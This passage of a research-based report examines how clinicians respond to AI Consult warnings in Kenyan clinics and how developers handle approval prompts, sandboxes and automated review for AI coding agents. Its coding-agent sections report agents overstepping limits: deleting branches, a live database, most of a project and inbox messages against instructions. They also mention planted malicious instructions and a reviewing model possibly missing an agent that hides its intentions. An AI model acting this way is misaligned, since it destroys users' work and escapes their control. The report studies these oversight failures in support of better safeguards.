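About half the visits still contained a treatment error by the panel's standard, which was strict enough to include things like missing advice to the patient. The raters often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a visit contained a treatment error was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because they didn't know who had used AI, this disagreement should mostly make a difference between the groups harder to detect, not create one.

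A bigger problem is that the raters saw only the notes. By the end, clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 for those without it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from those with the tool recording things that their colleagues also did but didn't write down.

The study did not show that the AI helped patients recover. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). About 60% of patients did not respond to the calls.

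### Getting clinicians to act on red warnings

Penda's main measure of uptake was the share of visits "left in red", where the model's last response on at least one part of the notes was still red. The software ran the same checks for clinicians without the tool, but didn't show them the results. These checks provide the denominator that accident files lack, the number of visits that would have ended with a red warning, although that number depends on the model's ratings.

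At the start, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red. Penda reviewed the warnings and found them generally sound, so bad advice was not the main reason clinicians didn't act on them. One reason was that responses arrived too late to be useful when many clinicians used the tool at once, until engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the visit, when the patient might already have collected the medicine.

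An infant's death in the first month shows why it could matter whether clinicians saw the warnings. The baby had vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and the model produced several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because red pop-ups were not yet appearing reliably and Penda had not started recording acknowledgements.

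From March, Penda ran what it calls active deployment:

- Respected colleagues in each clinic, known as peer champions, showed others how to use the tool and coached them every week.
- Training sessions covered real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red warning and improved the patient's care.
- Managers tracked each clinician's left-in-red rate and offered personal coaching, including on writing notes during the visit.
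- Clinicians received their own rate and saw which tenth of their colleagues they fell into. Many were surprised by how they compared.
- Penda publicly recognised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. Hospitals took several of these steps when they introduced crisis checklists, but their evidence of uptake was mostly staff's impressions of how often colleagues used the checklists. Penda's evidence that uptake rose is much stronger because it had computer logs and a comparison group.

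It is less clear how much of the rise was due to the campaign, because the faster software arrived at about the same time and no group had it without the coaching. The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4% in the first month (95% interval from a 3% increase to an 11% reduction) to 13% in the main period (7% to 18% reduction), but the intervals overlap. The campaign probably helped, since a faster pop-up alone wouldn't get clinicians to write their notes before the patient left. But as with the Cirrus parachute, several things changed together, and we can't tell from the data which mattered most.

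Clinicians also varied widely around the average. By the end, at least a tenth of those with the tool left no visits in red. Those who left the highest share of visits in red improved less and slipped back towards the end of the campaign. Korom and colleagues suggest these clinicians may have been generally disengaged.

### A randomised trial with no added incentives

Four days after that study ended, a team including three of the same Penda researchers began a trial in all 16 clinics, this time designed mainly to measure patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, whom the researchers randomly assigned to work with or without AI Consult. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so its results are closer to what another clinic might get by simply switching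 it on.

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel considered their response unjustified in 72%. Low compliance was therefore much more worrying at Penda than among the hospital prescribers, because pharmacists rarely wanted to change those prescribers' overrides of drug warnings.

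The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care or suffering harm. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU reports this as a 23% decrease in failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. The adjusted result probably points the other way because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another contributed 90 with it and 585 without.

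The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The control group may also have benefited from AI Consult indirectly. The trial began soon after the earlier study at the same company, so some control clinicians had presumably just spent weeks using the tool. Anything they learned from it would shrink the difference between the groups.

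### Avoiding red warnings or merely clearing them

A clinician can respond to a warning about a missing breathing rate by counting the child's breaths or by typing a plausible number. Either would clear the warning, and the notes would look the same. Typing a plausible number becomes more tempting once managers rank clinicians by how many warnings they clear.

The best evidence that clinicians learned to avoid triggering some warnings is the drop in visits that started red, meaning that the model's first response to some part of the notes was red. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of these visits fell from 45% to 35% during the 2025 study, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues found the same pattern in the history alone, which clinicians write first, so the fall was not just a result of earlier warnings improving the later notes.

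They could have done so by examining patients more carefully or by learning what the model expects to read. The physicians' ratings are some evidence of real improvement, since the physicians found errors in the treatment plan in 68% of visits that ended with a red warning about treatment, 54% that ended yellow and 34% that ended green. But the apparent benefit was larger when language models did the rating. GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while the physicians found 13% fewer. One would expect this gap if clinicians were partly writing to satisfy a language model, though the physicians' disagreements could also have diluted a real effect.

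The 2026 trial adds to the doubt. The panel was more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. But clinicians using the tool prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients, compared with 79% for those without it, and were no better at detecting high blood pressure or malnutrition. The fever comparison included only 315 patients, so it could have missed a modest change. Across all patients, antibiotic spending fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

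Clinicians most likely learned some medicine and some note-writing, but how much of each is unknown. Neither study checked the notes against a recording of the visit. Doing that for even a few hundred visits would help, as would switching the tool off for some experienced users and seeing whether their care stays better.

Penda also shouldn't want every clinician to clear every red warning. The panel judged about 4% of the advice in red warnings unsafe or inappropriate, and clinicians complained that they got red warnings for injections even when they had recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Clinicians determined to clear every warning will sometimes follow bad advice. A better target would let them refuse advice for a good reason, and managers could check a sample of the refusals.

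### Longer visits and interested parties

In the 2025 study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without. If the extra 3.4 minutes applied to 1,000 visits a day, Penda would need about 57 more hours of clinicians' time daily, or seven eight-hour shifts. The extra time was concentrated in visits where the model ran many checks, so clinicians probably spent it on the warnings. In the 2026 trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, with only a slight shift towards longer visits. Clinicians in the trial may have spent less time on the warnings because no campaign urged them to respond, or the two studies may have measured time differently.

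OpenAI paid for the first study, helped to analyse and report it, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Most of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda, the companies behind the tool. Random assignment and blinded rating limit how much these ties could have biased the error rates. The ties matter more for the judgement that AI Consult actively caused no harm, because Penda's own quality team reviewed the incidents. The 2026 trial was more independent. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI had no role in the design or analysis, although two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

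### Tools that staff ignored elsewhere

Penda was an unusually good place to try the tool. It had used electronic records since 2017, audited its clinicians regularly and could get its software rewritten within weeks. Those strengths make it easier to get clinicians to use the tool, but they may leave less room for it to improve care. A public clinic with paper notes might gain more from AI advice but couldn't run this tool.

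Uptake can be far lower elsewhere, even when a tool takes only minutes to use. *Improving Musculoskeletal Care Quality With a Web-Based Clinical Decision Support System*, a trial in UK primary care, found that clinicians used the system for only 8.6% of eligible patients. General practitioners, who saw such patients less often, used it less than colleagues who treated only muscle and joint problems. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reviewed 50 studies and found that only six reported usage rates, which ranged from 45% to 89% of eligible cases. Teams whose tools went unused have less reason to publish their usage rates, so the typical rate is probably lower.

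*What Designing AI Taught Me About Why Psychiatrists Ignore It* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) is a first-hand account by Lam, a psychiatry resident in Hong Kong who designed AI tools before training as a psychiatrist. Lam had once admired a startup's dashboard that flagged high-risk patients, then watched a nurse on a ward swipe away the same type of dashboard without looking. The nurse had four deteriorating patients and a fifth who was refusing medication. Lam adds that suicide-risk software may flag a quarter of the patients on an acute ward on an ordinary morning, after which staff stop reading the flags.

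Staff probably respond differently because of what each warning requires of them. The number of warnings can't be the whole explanation, because AI Consult initially gave a red warning in nearly half of all visits and clinicians still came to act on many of them. A red pop-up about an antibiotic concerns the patient in the room and suggests a step the clinician can take in a few seconds. A high-risk flag on a psychiatric ward gives a busy nurse a reason to worry about someone the staff may already be watching, without suggesting what to do next.

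## How developers respond to approval prompts from AI coding agents

A red pop-up at Penda interrupted a clinician only when the model had found a likely mistake. A coding agent asks for approval before certain kinds of action, such as running a command, whether or not anything looks wrong. Developers approve nearly all of these requests. Most are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that developers are careless. But surveys and accident reports suggest that many developers don't check requests closely, and that the prompts often give them little information to judge them by.

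### What the agent does and what the prompt shows

When a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, the agent's language model chooses an action, such as opening a file, and the program around the model carries it out and returns the result. The model then chooses the next action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a session can include hundreds of these rounds, and that the agent has the same access to the computer as the user.

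Anthropic makes Claude Code, one of the most widely used coding agents. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an agent may do something dangerous because it is too eager to finish the task, misjudges what an action will affect, or follows malicious instructions planted in a file or web page. An agent could also pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote that it had not seen this in practice. In incidents at the company, agents have deleted branches (separate versions of the code) from a server after misreading an instruction, and have tried to alter a live database.

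Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for approval before running a command or changing a file, whereas OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor let the agent change files within the project without asking.

The prompt usually shows the command the agent wants to run, but the command may not reveal much. Suppose a developer asks an agent to install a small program, and the prompt shows `python3 setup.py`. This means "run the Python code in the file setup.py", but the prompt doesn't show the code. The code might install the program and then save a harmless note saying "Hello" in the developer's home folder. The developer would have approved the note without knowing about it, and could have approved code that emptied the folder in the same way.

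Many prompts also offer to allow similar commands in future, which can authorise even more. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a dense line of code that checked for the file, replaced the word and searched for the old and new versions. The user allowed it and told Codex not to ask again about `sed -i`, a command that edits files directly. Codex could then use that command for other edits without asking.

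### What Anthropic's usage data show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for tasks.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% of these rules allow any command, and another 43% cover programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a command can.

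Anthropic sees the approval rate as a sign of approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without examining them after seeing many harmless ones. But the rate alone can't distinguish a careful user from a careless one. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful user who refuses all 10, plus 20 harmless ones that looked doubtful, approves 97%. A careless user who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but will usually approve all 10 harmful ones.

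The approval rate in Anthropic's earlier article was 93%. Growing inattention could explain the rise, but so could agents making fewer bad requests. Standing permissions should have lowered the rate, because they remove routine prompts and leave the unusual ones. Measuring attention directly requires inserting a request known to be dangerous. Anthropic did this in a test with 1,053 paid testers, and most of them approved the request.

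The rejected plans show that Claude Code users are willing to say no, but not that they should refuse more commands. Unlike a command, a plan is in plain language and arrives at a natural pause, and rejecting it is an ordinary way to ask for changes. It also covers what developers most often want to correct. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers can spot a misunderstanding in a plan, but rarely in a single command.

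Anthropic had a commercial reason to stress that approval prompts give little protection, since it was announcing that automated review would replace them by default. Independent studies also find that many developers approve actions without looking closely, though these studies rely on self-reports.

### When developers look more closely

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default.

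Respondents mostly reported paying more attention to riskier requests. 77% said they check more carefully when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 64% when it is unexpected. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it works only if the risk is visible, and a command like `python3 setup.py` gives no sign that it might delete something.

Familiarity made developers less attentive to approval prompts. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher because people tend not to notice this in themselves. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said that after many similar requests "I stopped caring". Another said that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster.

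Salerno and colleagues also list time pressure among the influences on scrutiny, but the evidence for it comes mainly from two interviews. One developer said they often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Another said they had three hours to deliver some work, so they read nothing, tested the result and shipped it. The second account concerns reviewing the agent's work rather than approving its requests. In the survey, 42% said they sometimes read less of the agent's displayed reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information, but this figure combines all three reasons.

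Wu and colleagues similarly found that half of their respondents sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. A deadline may therefore make developers read prompts less closely, but neither study compared approvals with and without one. Even without a deadline, a prompt puts some pressure on developers, because the agent may do nothing more until they answer.

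### Careful reviewers who still approve without looking

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. That figure exaggerates their carelessness, because the share for any one kind of action was lower, from 21% (reading passwords and other sensitive files) to 36% (using the internet or connected tools). Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can also be reasonable.

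Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that the two tasks differ because a reviewer can return to finished code and check it, whereas approving an action means predicting what it will do, often in the middle of other work. Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without close review.

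Developers who knew about the dangers didn't report being more careful. Among those who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users might hear of more incidents and also approve more requests, but the gap remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven kinds of action. Awareness probably doesn't cause carelessness, but these results give little reason to expect that hearing about incidents will be enough to get developers to read prompts.

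### Prompts in 290 reports of mishandled files

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. They judged that problems with user review had contributed to 105 (36%). In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. Six reports involved both.

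The larger group fails at readiness, the second of the five steps, because a prompt can't help anyone who has switched it off. Users may switch prompts off for one tedious job and regret it later. One Cursor user turned off protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Zhong and colleagues have no separate category for cases in which someone approved a clear prompt without reading it. People who have lost their files may not volunteer that they clicked too quickly, so the reports could understate inattention. Like records of skydiving deaths, the reports also omit most successes, so they can't show how often prompts work.

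Other causes were more common than user review. The model contributed to 168 reports, for instance by pursuing the wrong goal, and the software around it contributed to 218. Many reports had several causes. Some products filter commands by their text, but a filter that blocks the usual delete command doesn't stop an agent from deleting the same file with a Python program. When such a filter fails, the user may never see a prompt.

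### Warnings in web browsers

Web browsers have long had a similar problem. They may show a full-page warning when a site is on a list of dangerous sites, or when they can't confirm the site's identity (an SSL warning). The user can leave or click through. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how Firefox and Chrome users responded to 25.4 million of these warnings.

| Share of warnings clicked through | Firefox | Chrome |
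|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (a fake site that steals passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Unconfirmed identity (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most warnings of five of the six types. Nearly all the warnings about malicious software and phishing were true, whereas harmless mistakes in a site's setup often trigger warnings about its identity. Approval prompts resemble these identity warnings in that most of them also concern something harmless.

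Extra clicks don't seem to explain the gap between the browsers. Firefox users had to click three times to get past an identity warning, while Chrome users clicked once. But for malware and phishing warnings, Chrome required two clicks and Firefox one, and Chrome users still clicked through more often. So a second "Are you sure?" on an approval prompt would probably achieve little. The Shanghai hospital's system had more effect on prescriptions, perhaps because doctors had to revise the order or write a reason rather than just click again.

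Part of the gap came from differences between the browsers. Chrome blocked users from clicking through identity warnings on some important sites, which could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox also remembered exceptions, so it didn't repeat a warning the user had already clicked through, while Chrome did. Suppose someone leaves one suspicious site but visits another nine times. Firefox would record one click-through in two warnings (50%) and Chrome nine in ten (90%), although the person behaved the same way. Anthropic's 97% may be inflated in the same way if users repeatedly approve a harmless command they have already considered.

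The browser data also fit warning fatigue. Chrome users clicked through the most common identity error faster and more often than the rarer ones (82%, compared with 57% for expired certificates). Surprise may also have lowered the rate for expired certificates, because the site had worked before.

### Interruptions in the middle of a task

People neglect prompts when they are busy with another task, as well as when the prompts are repetitive. For one experiment in *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) taught 24 people which permissions a malicious browser add-on might request, then had them accept or reject requests while in a brain scanner. Participants answered 23% of the requests incorrectly while holding a seven-digit code in memory, compared with 9% just after recalling the code and 7% when they had no code to remember.

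In a larger online experiment, 856 people watched a short video and wrote a summary of it. Each saw a message offering to remove unwanted software from the computer. Between 74% and 87% ignored it when it appeared while they were in the middle of something, such as typing, compared with 22% to 46% when it appeared at a pause. People waiting for a page to load ignored it least often.

Each person in the online experiment saw only one message, so the interruption itself can reduce attention before fatigue sets in. The exact rates don't apply to coding agents, because participants could ignore the message, whereas an agent often needs an answer. An interrupted developer may be more likely to click "allow" than to ignore the prompt. The results still help explain why users engage more with plans, which they see before the work starts, than with commands that appear while they are doing something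 else.

Approval prompts are hard to move to a better moment. A message about unwanted software can wait for a page to load, but delaying an agent's request also delays the work.

### Whether to blame users, prompts or asking at all

An approval prompt can't protect a developer who doesn't read it, but reading every prompt may not be worth the time. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a careful check takes 20 seconds, a developer spends about five and a half hours checking for each harmful request. That is worthwhile for a company's customer database but not for a practice project with a backup. If prompts appeared only for riskier actions and one in 20 was harmful, checking would take less than seven minutes for each harmful request, so the same developer might read these prompts but skim the first set.

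Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, blame the design of approval systems and want to keep people involved. They argue that a user's instructions rarely contain everything the user wants. For example, whether an agent may delete all the temporary files in a folder depends on how the user works, and a more capable model would still lack that information if nobody provided it. They add that an attacker who fools the agent may also be able to fool a second model that checks it. As evidence that human approval is more reliable, they note that 15 of the 21 products they examined in April 2026 asked for approval while the agent was working.

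The argument about missing facts is strong, but it supports asking only about the few actions that depend on the user's wishes, not about every command. An approval isn't evidence of those wishes if the user hasn't read the request. The evidence from existing products is out of date, because Anthropic made automated review the default for individual and team users of Claude Code in August. Wang and colleagues write that users click through more than 90% of browsers' identity warnings without reading them, which conflicts with the 33% and 70% that Akhawe and Felt measured. The lower figures support their case for better design, since they suggest people heed some warnings.

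One way to improve the design is to show users what an action did and let them undo it. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them, usually at the end of the session. It still asks before the agent opens sensitive files, because reading a password can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes.

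With this approach, the user decides during a pause and judges a command's actual effects instead of the command itself. It can't undo a sent email or a change on another computer, though, and developers might skim a long list of changes just as they skim prompts. Wu and colleagues list the effect of previews on developers' decisions as an open question.

A refusal can also be unclear. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one developer who refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on another way. That is useful if the developer objected only to one command, but not if they objected to the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users specify which they mean.

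Anthropic has a model review most actions in place of the user. It concedes that this is arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully, and it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Automated review therefore makes developers somewhat safer if they had switched the prompts off, but may make them somewhat less safe if they had been reading every one.

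## Automated review and standing rules in place of approval prompts

Developers can replace most approval prompts by confining the agent to a sandbox, approving a plan at the start, setting rules in advance, or letting a model review the agent's actions. In Anthropic's test, automated review stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did. In a smaller experiment with non-programmers, approving each action worked at least as well as automated review, largely because the reviewing model there could only refer doubtful actions back to the user.

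### Limiting what the agent can reach

A sandbox is a set of limits that the computer's operating system enforces on the agent and on every program it starts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox in which the agent can change files only in chosen folders and connect only to approved servers. Both limits are necessary, because without the network limit the agent could send out a password it had read, and without the file limit it could escape the sandbox.

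The user switches the sandbox on with one command and adjusts the limits if the work requires it. The agent then asks for approval only when it tries to go beyond those limits. In Anthropic's internal use, this cut prompts by 84%. OpenAI has a similar sandbox for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at the company, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have needed approval.

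Like the automatic recovery system in a fighter aircraft, a sandbox works even if no one notices the danger. But it doesn't separate good commands from bad ones within its limits, so an agent can still ruin the project it is working on. The limits also have to be set correctly. Wang and colleagues cite a case from July 2025 in which an agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database because its sandbox let it write to live systems during development work.

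Tight limits are a nuisance because each new thing the agent needs to do may require a settings change. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch to a mode with no enforced limits, or write a rule that lets every command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox.

### Approving a plan first

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan. It normally can't edit the code until the user accepts the plan, and the user can rewrite the plan or send it back with comments. Users reject plans often enough to suggest that many read them. But many of those rejections presumably have little to do with safety, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how much harm plan approval prevents.

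A plan lists the steps the agent expects to take, but not every command it will run. When users accept a plan, they therefore also choose whether to approve each edit themselves or leave the checks to automated review. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code normally blocks edits during planning, but if the user has made the mode that skips permission checks available in that session, it only instructs the model not to edit.

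### Setting rules in advance

Claude Code users can write rules that allow a type of command, forbid it, or require approval each time. A rule that forbids a command applies in every mode, even the one that skips other checks. The user decides once for all later cases, which works well when they are sure. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) describes engineers at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, who forbid the most dangerous deletion commands.

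Everything else is much harder to foresee. Wang and colleagues point out that most users can't write formal rules, and that one system using a language model to write them produced only 71% of the rules needed. They also note that products have no systematic way to narrow permissions after users click "always allow".

Instructions in plain language are easier to give but less dependable. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It deleted messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Automated review in Claude Code makes such instructions more dependable, because the reviewing model treats one like "don't push" as a reason to block the action. But the model checks the conversation for the instruction each time, so the block can be lost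 if Claude Code drops that message when it condenses a long session. For users who need a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a rule that forbids the command.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode combines the user's rules with automated review. Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", as in an example that Anthropic adapted from its own incident log. The agent lists the branches and then tries to delete several of them from the server. Claude Code handles each action in a fixed order:

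1. It checks the user's rules. A forbidden command stops here, and an "ask" rule usually produces a prompt. Claude Code ignores very broad permissions in auto mode, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the review.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, apart from a few protected ones. Listing the branches is harmless, so it goes ahead.
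3. It sends everything else, including the deletion, to a separate model. In a quick first pass, the model answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons through the case before deciding.
4. If the model blocks the action, Claude Code tells the agent, which usually looks for a safer way to continue.

Auto mode should block this deletion, because it is permanent and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

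The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve a command, but the model also lacks some context. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the model has no way to check whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

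The user still makes some decisions. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, prompts come back until the user approves the action. The user can also open a list of blocked actions and approve one by hand. In an unattended session nobody can answer, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with other work.

In tests that Anthropic published in March 2026, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, these rates imply about five false alarms for every correct block. People would probably start to ignore an alarm that was wrong so often, but in auto mode the agent handles most of the false alarms, usually by making one more attempt.

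OpenAI's version for Codex reviews only actions that leave the sandbox. In the sample above, it approved 713 of the 720 requests, or 99%, a slightly higher rate than that of Claude Code's human users. The agent found another way in four of the seven refused cases and asked the user in the other three, so the user saw three prompts instead of 720. In OpenAI's artificial test cases, the reviewer stopped 90% of the overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it is no guarantee and might not catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

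### Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic compared it with people answering approval prompts. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a practice environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

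Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). The published counts are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than auto mode alone. If testers had been as likely to refuse the 116 commands auto mode missed as any others (13.6%), they would have stopped about 16 of them. The shortfall is unlikely to be chance, so these commands were probably harder for people to recognise too.

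Human review may still be useful. The testers had to answer every prompt, and a developer who saw only a few doubtful commands a week might read them more closely, but the test didn't include that arrangement.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers. But fatigue during the session can explain only a small part of the low overall rate. If they had kept refusing 17% throughout, testers would have stopped about 179 commands, 36 more than they did. Most testers approved the dangerous command even near the start, perhaps because they didn't understand it or already had the habit of clicking "allow".

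The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own code. Developers protecting their own files would probably do better, but it is hard to guess by how much. Anthropic was also testing its own product. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100% in this test, and Anthropic didn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused.

The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas auto mode has more trouble judging what the user has permitted. Yan cites an outside stress test with deliberately ambiguous requests, in which automated review missed some actions that went beyond what the user had permitted. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wants more outside confirmation that it withstands malicious instructions. Willison would rather keep agents away from data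 and tools that could do harm, which is the idea behind a sandbox.

Even so, developers would have to refuse more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match auto mode. The limitations make the size of the gap uncertain, but they probably don't reverse it for commands as plainly dangerous as these.

Automated review could also lead people to supervise less. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. In the test, 910 dangerous commands got past the testers and 116 got past auto mode, so agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands to cancel the benefit. Anthropic says business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. If the risk grows in proportion to the work, that increase is far too small to cancel the benefit.

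### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also reviewed real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

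This comparison is observational, because users chose their own mode. One engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each command himself, as Anthropic recommends. If many users do this, manual sessions include more work that could cause serious harm, and they would look worse even if both checks were equally good. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so the percentages could shift if the safety systems flag auto and manual sessions for different reasons. The data are consistent with auto mode being safer but add little to the test.

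### Standing rules that mostly said "ask"

Yan ran an experiment in August 2026 with 113 US adults who had no professional software background. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions that involved email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the request, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

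One group approved every action, and another had automated review. The third group first set a standing rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each category, they chose whether the assistant could act automatically, had to ask first or could never act.

The group with standing rules blocked about 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% for the group that approved every action and 54% for the group with automated review. After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approving every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead in all three groups.

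Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day:

| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision to a moment when people often say yes, even though it feels cautious. Before the simulated day, participants had also answered questions about similar situations. In 56 cases, they had said that the assistant should never do such a thing, but their rule was "ask". When prompted, they approved 24 of the 56.

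Participants may have chosen "ask" for some rules because the categories were broad. Forbidding all spending, for instance, would have blocked the ride to the airport. But 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" for private information, even though no necessary action involved it. They didn't know which actions were coming, so keeping their options open was reasonable.

It is less clear why people with standing rules approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, while people asked about every action approved 40%. Part of the gap could arise because people who strongly objected to an action had chosen "never" and saw no prompt for it. But this can't explain why the group with standing rules blocked less overall, since the total in the table counts those actions as blocked. Setting the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's data can't show whether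 it did.

Yan later recruited extra people for the standing-rules group alone, so the assignment wasn't fully random. The result was similar among the 94 participants recruited earlier, with a gap of 25 points. Standing rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 but didn't reliably save time once setup was included, though they probably would over weeks of use.

### Why people did better in Yan's experiment

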